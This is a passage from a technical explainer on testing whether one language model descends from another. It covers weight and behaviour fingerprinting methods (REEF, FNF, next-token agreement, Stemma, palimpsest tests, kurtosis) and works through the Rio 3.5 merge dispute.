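Any competent model will probably represent two recipes similarly, whatever weights it started from, because recipes continue in similar ways and predicting them well requires similar internal information about both. Training on similar text therefore leads independent models to group texts similarly, even though their individual weights do not correspond.

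CKA also exaggerates a partial resemblance, because it gives large variations much more weight than small ones. Suppose that half of the variation in both models' vectors lies along one direction that reflects the same property of the texts, such as their length. The other half is spread over ten directions that have nothing in common between the models. If the shared direction has a variance of 10 and each of the others has a variance of 1, then

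CKA = (10 × 10) / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 100/110

or 0.91, although the models share only half of their variation.

Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on the 90 independent pairs they used to test AWM. The mean similarity was 42.47% for models with about 7 billion weights and 47.44% for those with about 13 billion. Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B scored 94.8%, which fits the training-data explanation, since OpenLLaMA's developers trained it on similar text to reproduce Meta's original LLaMA. Other results fit less well. Mistral-7B scored 83% with MPT-7B but only 35% with Llama-2-7B, and there is no obvious reason for its training data to be so much closer to MPT's. A few dominant directions might be responsible, as in the calculation above.

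Scores for independent pairs have a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, and even a perfect 100% is less than two standard deviations above the mean. REEF still ranked fine-tunes correctly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The AUC was 0.857 after continued pretraining, 0.692 after pruning and 0.508 after upcycling. With a threshold that let through 1% of the independent pairs, REEF found only 18 of the 60 descendants.

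Zeng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the result depends heavily on the set-up. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which also used REEF's measure as a baseline, reports a score of 0.42 for OpenLLaMA-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Zeng and colleagues reported 94.8% for OpenLLaMA-7B and the base version. The choice of version can't explain much of this gap, because the base and chat versions scored 0.988 with each other. The gap probably comes from the texts or the layer used. A REEF score therefore means little without control pairs measured in exactly the same way.

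### The Functional Network Fingerprint

Functional Network Fingerprint (FNF) is based on a technique that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that become active together. Liu and colleagues run ten passages of Wikipedia text through both models and record a layer's output vector at every token. They then use independent component analysis to find 64 groups of vector entries in each model that tend to rise and fall together. For each group, they average the activity at each token to produce a curve.

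For each pair of curves, one from each model, FNF computes the rank correlation and averages it over the ten passages. The final score is the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages. Reordering a model's vector entries changes the positions of a group's members but not the group's curve, and the two models' vectors can differ in length.

| Pair | Relationship | CKA | FNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Parent and child | 0.988 | 0.949 |
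| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Siblings | 0.970 | 0.833 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Siblings | 0.740 | 0.596 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | Parent and child | 0.323 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | Same developer | 0.796 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B | Independent | 0.794 | 0.377 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B | Independent | 0.907 | 0.322 |

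On these pairs FNF does better than CKA, which scores ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 as more alike than two fine-tunes of Llama 2. FNF also links SOLAR to Mistral, whereas modelDNA returned no match because SOLAR has extra layers. Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong. Every known descendant in their tests exceeded that threshold, though a model with half its weights pruned scored only 0.5007.

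The evidence against false positives is weak because the study has only seven clearly independent pairs. The highest of 4,096 correlations will be well above zero by chance, by an amount that depends on the texts. The published algorithm also assumes curves of equal length, which two models produce only if their tokenizers split the text into the same number of tokens. Six of the seven independent pairs have different tokenizers, so poor alignment may explain some of their low scores.

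The Qwen result is the most worrying for lineage testing because a score near 0.57 may reflect either a shared training recipe or shared weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.575 with its counterpart from an earlier generation and 0.537 with a smaller model from its own series. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the models belong to one family, but SOLAR, which inherited Mistral's weights, scored 0.574.

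### Agreement on the next token

When a model is available only as a service, the examiner has to compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same T short random prompts to both models and count how often the next token is the same:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".

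No fixed value of μ indicates descent, since unrelated models also agree fairly often. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' collections, the two most similar pretrained models agreed on 64% of the prompts. They therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its parents. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

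Each comparison is a z-test of two proportions. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. The average m is 0.575, and

z = (0.60 − 0.55) / √(2m(1 − m)/T) = 0.05/0.0221 = 2.26

which gives a p-value of about 0.012. The Holm–Bonferroni correction then tightens the threshold to allow for repeated testing. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05. (This is stricter than necessary, because the candidate already has to beat every control.)

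Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections. In the default version of the test, the examiner does not suspect a particular parent and picks the most similar candidate. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of descendants that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
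|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Nikolić and colleagues got similar results from 500 prompts by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most. If the examiner names one suspected parent in advance, such as a declared base, precision is close to 100% and recall is about the same.

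Precision falls as the number of prompts rises because the test's null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with a control, not that the two models are independent. Two models can agree unusually often because they learned from the same text, and with enough prompts the test will detect this too. In the example above, the same five-point difference over 3,000 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.00004, with no change in the models' history. The 5% significance level therefore limits errors due to the choice of prompts, but it doesn't limit how often the test wrongly identifies a model as a descendant.

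The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialist medical and coding models. If no control is a coding model, any two coding models will look related.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* compares two Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights, trained in separate runs, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. None of the ten controls exceeded 64.5%, so the z-test wrongly linked the two runs, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the Pile, which probably made the agreement higher than random prompts would have, but only a control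 trained on the same text would have prevented the mistake.

The prompt format can also ruin the test. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test on 770 pairs from 56 models. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing, when each model received prompts in its recommended format. In that second setup, base models got plain text, while most of their descendants got the same text inside a chat template, which adds markers and sometimes hidden instructions. An examiner who uses a commercial chat service often can't avoid the template.

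### Shared wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues designed their own test, also called Stemma, to be less sensitive to wording. It uses multiple-choice questions, so replies that pick the same option match even if they are worded differently. From 3,000 exam questions, Stemma selects 40 that the source model consistently answers wrongly and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. The suspect model is given each question with the options in four different orders, and the score is the share of its 160 replies that repeat the source's wrong choice.

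Any good model may give the right answer, so agreement on right answers is weak evidence of descent. Scholars who trace the descent of medieval manuscripts rely on copied variants for a similar reason. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option as its Instruct version 32 times and the same option as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, the latter being the number expected from random guessing among four options.

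Across the 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. It identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. The examiner needs the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text output from the suspect model. Since the questions come from a public exam set, a developer who expected the test could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues say the scores shouldn't be the sole basis for an accusation.

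### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, co-authored by Zhu, tests for descent using the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize recently seen training passages slightly better than earlier ones, so the final model retains a faint record of that order, much as a palimpsest, a reused parchment, retains traces of erased writing. A descendant inherits this record with the weights, but two models don't come to share it just by training on the same text.

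The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original developer's randomised training run. To test it, the developer samples passages from the training data and records each passage's position in the run and the probability the suspect model assigns to it. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the probabilities and positions. A positive correlation means the suspect model tends to assign higher probabilities to later passages.

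The p-values are exact because the developer shuffled the data at random. As with the hidden units in Zhu and colleagues' test, every order of the passages was equally likely, and an independent suspect has no connection to the order the developer used. The p-values remain exact even if the suspect learned from the same passages or some passages are easier to predict than others, because neither affects the shuffle. The test needs no assumption about how similar independent models are, whereas Nikolić and colleagues' test relies on a faulty one.

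The test requires randomly shuffled training data. If a developer puts easy text first and hard text last, the positions are no longer random, and an independent model could show a correlation. Many developers train in several stages with different data, but the test remains valid within any stage whose data they shuffled.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a million passages, the correlation for an independent model has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. Some passages are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. To reduce it, the test subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives to each passage, which cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

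The team tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Unrelated models, including Llama 3 8B, gave p-values above 0.1 on the Pythia data. The p-value was still below 10⁻¹⁰ for an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the passages used in the test.

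The test also exposed an apparent labelling mistake. EleutherAI, the organisation behind Pythia, describes one 2.8-billion-weight model as trained on the Pile without duplicates. The model showed no correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91) but a very strong one with the order of the full Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Outsiders could check this because EleutherAI had published both orders.

The test works best with token probabilities, but an examiner can estimate them from text by checking whether the service's next token matches the one in the training passage. One sample for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B, and taking four samples per passage lowered it to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The team estimated that a test would cost $179.20 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, assuming 8 million passages of eight tokens each, which they say is typically enough for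 a p-value below 0.001. The query counts are worth checking before planning a test, because the paper gives the same budgets in tokens in one place and in 64-token passages in another, a 64-fold difference.

Requiring the training order is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Few developers publish that order, so usually only the original developer can run the test. The team suggests that a developer could disclose the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

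Two other versions work when the examiner has only text that somebody has already generated. One counts short phrases that the text shares with the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in the training run. It needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other repeats the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the test lost its statistical power when the suspect model had been fine-tuned on data equal to about 1% of the original training run.

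These versions work because a model's text carries traces of its training order. A student model trained on enough of that text could pick up the traces without inheriting any weights. A low p-value would then be correct, because the student would not be independent of the original run, but it would not show descent. The signal is probably much fainter in a student than in a true descendant.

### Names, odd abilities and leaked identifiers

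Public accusations often start from simpler evidence than a statistical test, such as a model naming the wrong developer when asked who made it. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT. OpenAI has never released ChatGPT's weights, so DeepSeek couldn't have started from them in the ordinary way. More likely, V3's training data contained ChatGPT's answers, either because DeepSeek collected them or because they are common on the web.

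The name a model gives for itself can also come from its chat template rather than its weights. If the user supplies no system prompt, the template for Qwen2.5's Instruct models inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. An unrelated model that uses a copy of this template could therefore also call itself Qwen. A model that gives the name its developer chose may still descend from another developer's model, because a small amount of fine-tuning can teach a descendant a new name.

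Unusual abilities can be more informative. In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that its code closely resembled that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM developers then found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua. They had trained their own model to do this on images they had labelled and not released. Llama3-V also made many of the same mistakes as their model. Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised, and the model was withdrawn.

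The Llama3-V team had no obvious source for this skill except MiniCPM. A general skill such as arithmetic would have proved nothing, because many developers train for it. Distillation could have passed the skill on, but someone would have had to show MiniCPM many pictures of such characters and save the answers, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Leaked training data was another possibility. Both developers openly started from Llama 3, so their language models' weights were likely to be very similar anyway. The useful comparison would have been between the parts that handle images, or between the changes each developer had made to Llama 3.

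A leaked identifier is a different kind of evidence because it comes from the service's software, not the model. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released its model Composer 2 without naming the base. A user found an internal model identifier that appeared to refer to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further.

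Distillation can't put a model identifier in a service's software. But the identifier may not name the model that answers most requests. It could be left over from an earlier experiment, refer to a backup model that handles some of the requests, or name the request format. In the Composer 2 case, Cursor's confirmation settled which base model was used. Without it, the identifier would have been a good reason to ask for the weights.

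### Distillation and descent

Distillation is the most serious alternative explanation for a behavioural match, because its purpose is to make one model behave like another. It can pass on a teacher's style, skills, mistakes and even its name, so stronger evidence of resemblance doesn't necessarily make descent more likely than distillation.

A model's history can also include both inherited weights and distillation. NVIDIA documents that it post-trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. An examiner who looked only at how NVIDIA's model reasons could name R1 as its ancestor instead of Qwen.

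The 56 models in the Stemma study include six that their developers trained on another model's outputs, and Zhang and colleagues label these by the origin of their weights. Stemma's high overall accuracy suggests that it can usually identify a student's own base despite moderate distillation. But judging by the models' names, none of the teachers is among the 14 source models, so the study doesn't show how often Stemma would mistake a student for a descendant of its teacher, which is the error that matters most in an accusation.

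Accusations of distillation and of undeclared descent require different evidence. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on a large scale. If Moonshot did this, its models could behave like American ones without sharing any weights with them. Composer 2 inherited its weights from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A behavioural test might detect both relationships, but its score alone wouldn't distinguish them.

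### Weights and behaviour side by side

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, applied one weight-based tool and one behavioural tool to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. These models suit the purpose because NVIDIA documents that it built some from Qwen checkpoints, some from Llama checkpoints and some from its own base models. The team works for Cisco, which makes the weight-based tool, and VAIL, which makes the behavioural one, so neither company was a neutral judge.

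Cisco's Model Provenance Kit combines five signals computed from the weights. VAIL's tool runs a model on fixed input tokens and builds a fingerprint from its logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, so it wouldn't work on a service that returns only text. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues counted the Qwen models among the 15 most similar of 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar of 1,159 in VAIL's.

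| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, weights | Qwen share of neighbours, behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the three groups in the order that the documented bases predict. Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models' scores to the groups 100,000 times, and with Cisco's tool no reassignment fitted the predicted order as well as the actual scores did. Some of the models are close variants of each other, so this test somewhat overstates the evidence.

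The models built on NVIDIA's own bases (middle row) had no more Qwen neighbours than expected when compared by weights, but more than expected when compared by behaviour. Distillation could explain this, since NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights. Chang and colleagues suggest training data or teacher models as one possible explanation, but they can't rule out differences between the catalogues or chance. The behavioural figure comes from only ten models, whose individual shares ranged from 1% to 38%.

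The same spread makes these averages a poor guide to any single model. With Cisco's tool, the Qwen-based models and those built on NVIDIA's own bases each ranged from 7% to 33%. An examiner who has the weights would learn much more by comparing a Nemotron model directly with its declared Qwen checkpoint than by counting the model's neighbours.

How to interpret such a study also depends on what it means by provenance. Chang and colleagues count both direct descent and formal distillation as provenance links, but not training on synthetic data alone. Under that definition, a student and its teacher can be linked even if a perfect weight test would find them independent.

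<!-- Note to the editor: no source page covers DeepSeek V3's identity answers, Llama3-V or Composer 2; those accounts rest on general knowledge and need checking. The Moonshot accusation comes from the background summary (The Next Web, September 2026). REEF is described from the AWM and FNF papers. Rio 3.5 is left out for want of a source. -->

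## Finding the direction of descent, omitted ancestors and merges

AWM and the matching of hidden units can show almost beyond doubt that two checkpoints are related, but not which is the parent. The direction is often obvious because one model came out long before the other, but less so when two developers accuse each other of copying. To settle such a case from the weights, an examiner needs either a quantity that changes in a known direction during training or a third checkpoint for comparison.

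### A statistic that drifts during training

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for a property of the weights that rises or falls steadily as training goes on. They tracked variance, skewness, entropy and kurtosis while fine-tuning five image-recognition models, and only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction. It measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from outliers:

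k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w stands for the weights in one matrix, μ is their mean and E is the average over the matrix. Ten weights, five of them 1 and five −1, have a kurtosis of 1. If one of the 1s becomes 3 and one of the −1s becomes −3, the average square is 2.6 and the average fourth power is 17, so the kurtosis rises to 17/2.6², or about 2.5. A model's score is the sum of the kurtosis values over its layers.

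The score rose during pretraining on broad data and fell during fine-tuning on a narrow task. Horwitz and colleagues suggest, without proof, that large, varied datasets push the weights towards more diverse values, while a narrow task needs fewer extreme ones. If this holds, the parent has the higher score when the child was fine-tuned on a narrow task, and the lower score when the child was trained further on broad data.

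### From pairs to family trees

With more than two models, the examiner also has to work out which are directly connected. Horwitz and colleagues use the distance between two models' weights, averaged over the layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of training steps separating the two models in the tree.

Geometry explains why distance works so well. If two siblings each moved a distance r from their parent, in directions at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras they are r√2 apart, so each is closer to the parent than to its sibling. Horwitz and colleagues found this pattern even in three models they fine-tuned identically except for the random seed.

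For models fine-tuned with LoRA, they instead measure how far apart two models are by the rank of the difference between their weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. LoRA changes each weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices, and a LoRA of rank 16 adds a change of rank 16 at most. Two siblings with LoRAs of ranks 16 and 8 can therefore differ by up to rank 24.

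An algorithm then searches for the tree with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis scores. Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis scores of 50, 48 and 47. The distance is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 1.4 between A and C. B is in the middle because linking it to both A and C gives the lowest total distance. If all three are fine-tunes, A is the root because it has the highest kurtosis, so the history is A → B → C. If the examiner mislabels the later training as broad pretraining, the algorithm returns C → B → A instead.

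Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on vision models they had fine-tuned themselves. The first four collections below each contain five trees of 21 models. A link counts as correct only if both the parent and the direction are right.

| Collection | Models | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA with one fixed rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
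| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 105 | 83% or 90% |
| One tree with five generations | 121 | 79% |

For the mixed collection, the paper gives 83% in its table and 90% in its text. All five trees scored 90%, so 90% is probably right. The errors in the fully fine-tuned collection came from two trees in which the kurtosis indicated the wrong direction. The method also got three of the four links right among five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but only with the sign of the kurtosis score reversed. The reversal was needed because each version had received further broad training.

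### When the direction signal fails

That reversal is the method's main weakness. Horwitz and colleagues supply the kind of training each model went through, arguing that people generally know whether a model is a foundation model or a specialised one. But the parties to a dispute over who copied whom may disagree about exactly this. Long continued pretraining on code is also hard to classify, because it is both broad and specialised.

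The signal also depends on successful training. In one test, models trained at the two highest learning rates failed to converge, and their scores did not fall steadily. In successful runs, the score became noisy once performance on held-out data stopped improving. A short reinforcement learning run on a language model might not change the score by more than this noise, and Horwitz and colleagues tested no language models.

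A developer could also fake the signal by multiplying the up weights of a few hidden units by large factors, which would create outliers and raise the kurtosis. The rescaling symmetry of hidden units makes this possible without changing the model's outputs. Kurtosis is therefore useful for organising a large collection of models whose developers had no reason to deceive anyone, but it is too unreliable to decide a contested case.

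The order of the training data offers firmer evidence. The 2025 palimpsest test checks whether a model assigns higher probabilities to passages that came later in a training run. Suppose a developer shuffled the data for the last stage of model A's training and kept a record of the order. A model that existed before that stage can't reflect the shuffled order, so if model B does, B is not A's parent. The developer must show that the record is genuine, since someone could choose an order afterwards to fit B. Distillation from A might also leave a faint signal.

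### Adding a third checkpoint

If the examiner has a checkpoint O from which both A and B descend, the weights themselves can show the direction. The method is to subtract O from both models and ask how much of A's change is present in B's:

(B − O) ≈ α × (A − O)

The α that minimizes the squared error is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two differences, divided by the sum of the squared entries of A − O. The cosine between the differences measures how good the fit is.

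If B descends from A, B contains A's whole change from O plus a further change. For example, if A − O is (3, 0) and the later training added (0, 4), then B − O is (3, 4). The fit gives α = 9/9 = 1, with a cosine of 0.6. Fitting in the opposite direction, as though A descended from B, gives α = 9/25 = 0.36, which is the cosine squared. The table shows the values expected if each round of training changes the weights at right angles to the others.

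| History of B | α | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Descendant of A | 1 | Below 1 |
| Ancestor of A | The cosine squared | Below 1 |
| Sibling of A, with O as the last shared ancestor | 0 | 0 |
| Merge of A and O | A's share of the merge | 1 |

Real changes are only roughly at right angles, so the values will be approximate. O also has to be the right checkpoint. If A and B both come from a later, unreleased version of O, both differences include the training between O and that version, and siblings will have a cosine above zero.

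### Rio 3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro

A dispute over Rio 3.5 Open 397B centred on this fit. IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's IT company, released the 397-billion-weight model in June 2026. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), IplanRIO originally described it on Hugging Face as its own development, post-trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. FriendliAI's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* preserves part of that description, including the declared base.

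On June 14, the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI objected in a GitHub post, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*. Writing on the laboratory's behalf, 00INDEX said that Rio was a direct merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, with no evidence of any training by IplanRIO. Nex-AGI had built Nex-N2-Pro by post-training the same Qwen checkpoint for programming and agentic work, as it documents in *Nex-N2-mini*.

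An ordinary similarity test would have been little help here. Rio, Nex and Qwen share nearly all of their weights' values through the common base, so every pair would look closely related. Nex-AGI removed the common part. If

Rio = α × Nex + (1 − α) × Qwen

then subtracting Qwen from both sides leaves

(Rio − Qwen) = α × (Nex − Qwen)

For a toy model with three weights, let Nex − Qwen be (2, −1, 3) and Rio − Qwen be (1.2, −0.6, 1.8). The products of matching entries add up to 2.4 + 0.6 + 5.4 = 8.4, and the squared entries of Nex − Qwen add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. So α = 8.4/14 = 0.6, and the fit is perfect because Rio − Qwen is exactly 0.6 times Nex − Qwen. If an unrelated fine-tune differed from Qwen by (1, 2, 0), the products would be 2, −2 and 0, which add up to 0, so α would be 0.

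AkitaOnRails reports Nex-AGI's results for the main parts of the network. The last column can be calculated from the cosine c, because the part of Rio − Qwen left over after the fit is √(1 − c²) times as long as the whole difference.

| Part of the network | α | Cosine | Unexplained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% |
| Output matrix | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% |
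| Linear attention (a cheaper variant) | 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% |

The routed experts hold 387 billion of the weights, and α varied by only about 0.0016 among them. The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026) points out that unrelated directions in tensors this large have cosines of about ±0.0001, so a cosine of 0.99 is thousands of standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

Other fine-tunes of Qwen are a better comparison than chance, because two teams that fine-tune the same base for programming might change it in somewhat similar ways. Independent models can likewise have similar curves of standard deviations. The post reproduced in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) asserts that other fine-tunes can't be explained as blends. The hardest control would be a second run of Nex-AGI's post-training with a different seed, although it would be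 surprising if even that came near 0.99.

Together, α and the cosine also rule out the ordinary histories in the earlier table. If IplanRIO had only trained Nex-N2-Pro further, α would be close to 1. If Rio were an ancestor of Nex, or both came from an unreleased later version of Qwen, the cosine could be at most about √0.571, or 0.76, given an α of 0.571. The observed cosine is 0.993, which fits only a straight line through the three models.

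A straight line alone doesn't show which model somebody computed from the other two. Nex-AGI could have made its model by multiplying the change from Qwen to Rio by 1.75. But Rio lies between the other two, as a merge normally does, and the behavioural evidence also pointed to Nex as the source. Nex-AGI removed the hidden instruction that told the model it was Rio, then asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers, mentioned Nex-AGI in 88 and never called itself Rio. Such answers are weak evidence in general, but this model also repeated a description of Nex-AGI's origins word for word.

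The published test results fit the same history, with Rio scoring between Qwen and Nex-N2-Pro on two tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal, IplanRIO reported 70.8 for Rio and 52.5 for Qwen, and Nex-AGI reported 75.3 for Nex-N2-Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Rio scored 58.1 and Qwen 50.9, and LabIndex's *Nex-N2* lists 58.8 for Nex-N2-Pro. The two teams may have run the tests differently, so these results add only a little evidence.

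### IplanRIO's explanation and the missing replication

About an hour after the accusation, by AkitaOnRails' account, IplanRIO changed its description of the model. The revised page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, lists both Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen as ingredients of a merge. According to the page, the final model also went through on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects answers written by the model being trained. IplanRIO apologised and said it had mistakenly uploaded the merged model instead of the final one. It gave the same explanation in a statement to the Brazilian site TecMundo, quoted in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026).

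A wrong upload is possible, but it doesn't explain why the original description left out Nex. If the merge was always the first step, Nex was an ancestor of the final model as well.

Fitting a later upload in the same way could test this explanation. Distillation would change the weights further after the merge, probably mostly at right angles to Nex's change. The correct final model should therefore have nearly the same α as the first upload, about 0.57 to 0.59, but a lower cosine. A very different α would suggest that IplanRIO had made the model some other way.

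The detailed figures come from Nex-AGI, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. AkitaOnRails found the evidence strong but did not repeat the analysis. In *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a compressed copy of the model, tarruda repeats the finding but says he hadn't verified it. The Context judges the proof technically sound but reports no calculations of its own. The best corroboration is therefore IplanRIO's admission, which confirms which models were merged but not in what proportions.

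Replication would take little computing, because an examiner needs only matching pieces of the three models. With a million sampled weights, chance typically moves the cosine by only about 0.001. Access is the bigger problem, because IplanRIO removed many of the original weight files after the accusation. A compressed copy might still work. Compression errors could be larger than the whole difference between Rio and Qwen, which would lower the cosine a great deal. But those errors should have little to do with Nex's changes, so over enough weights they would mostly cancel out of α.

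### What the remaining misfit could be

A perfect merge would have a cosine of 1, but Nex-AGI's figures leave 12–18% of the length of Rio − Qwen unexplained. Rounding may account for all of this. If IplanRIO stored the merged weights to the usual 8 significant bits, rounding would typically change each one by about 0.15%. This would produce a 12% misfit in the experts if Rio − Qwen were about 1.3% as long as the weights. Nex − Qwen would then be about 2.3% as long as the weights, which is an ordinary amount of change for post-training.

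An examiner who has the files can easily test the rounding explanation by blending the Nex and Qwen weights, rounding the result to the same format as Rio's stored weights and comparing the two. If Rio is a plain merge and the examiner has found the exact α, nearly every weight should be identical, which would be even stronger evidence than a cosine of 0.99.

α is 0.571 in the experts and about 0.585 in attention, a gap nine times the variation among the experts, and rounding doesn't obviously explain it. IplanRIO may have merged different parts in different proportions, or used a merging method that alters some changes before adding them. It may also have started from a slightly different version of Nex-N2-Pro or included a third model.

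The unexplained part could also include some training by IplanRIO. That part is about 7–11% as long as Nex-AGI's own change to Qwen, which leaves little room for heavy post-training. But the cosine can't rule out a short run of reinforcement learning, which barely moves the weights. According to IplanRIO, the first upload was the merge before any distillation, which makes such a run unlikely for that file.

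### A true base and an incomplete declaration

IplanRIO's original declaration was accurate but incomplete. Qwen was both a direct ingredient of Rio and an ancestor of it through Nex. Any sound test of Rio against its declared base would have confirmed the relationship. The difference between Rio and that base would have looked like the result of ordinary post-training, which it was, but Nex-AGI had done that training.

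The headline recipe of 60% Nex and 40% Qwen somewhat obscures how much Nex, the omitted model, contributed. Nex is itself Qwen plus a change, so Rio is all of Qwen plus about 57% of that change. Nex therefore supplied what distinguished Rio from Qwen, its declared base, including the training for work as an agent.

People who publish models often name a distant ancestor and leave out the immediate parent. Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that about 330,000 contained useful information on a model's origin. After reading a random sample of 500 descriptions, they estimated that fewer than half of those 330,000 included the actual parent; many gave only the root of the family.

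To find an omitted ancestor, an examiner needs a copy of it, or of a close relative, to compare with the checkpoint. Nex-AGI could run the fit because it recognised its own model, and others could in principle repeat it because Nex-N2-Pro was public. Without Nex-N2-Pro, an examiner would have had nothing to fit the difference Rio − Qwen to.

An examiner who doesn't know which model is missing can try every public fine-tune of the declared base, and the same method can test for several merged models at once. For example, if the suspect differs from the base by (1.3, 0.1, 1.5), fitting the earlier difference (2, −1, 3) gives a coefficient of 7/14, or 0.5, and fitting (1, 2, 0) gives 1.5/5, or 0.3. Adding the two differences, scaled by these coefficients, reproduces the suspect's difference exactly. Separate fits work here because the two differences are at right angles. If one candidate descends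 from another, their differences overlap, and the examiner has to fit them jointly.

Merges of models with unrelated starting weights have no common base to subtract, so the examiner compares the weights directly. Horwitz and colleagues averaged three unrelated vision models two at a time, in equal parts, and fine-tuned the results. They measured the cosine similarity between each resulting model's weights and the average weights of each original model's fine-tunes.

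| Merge | ImageNet model | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet model and MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

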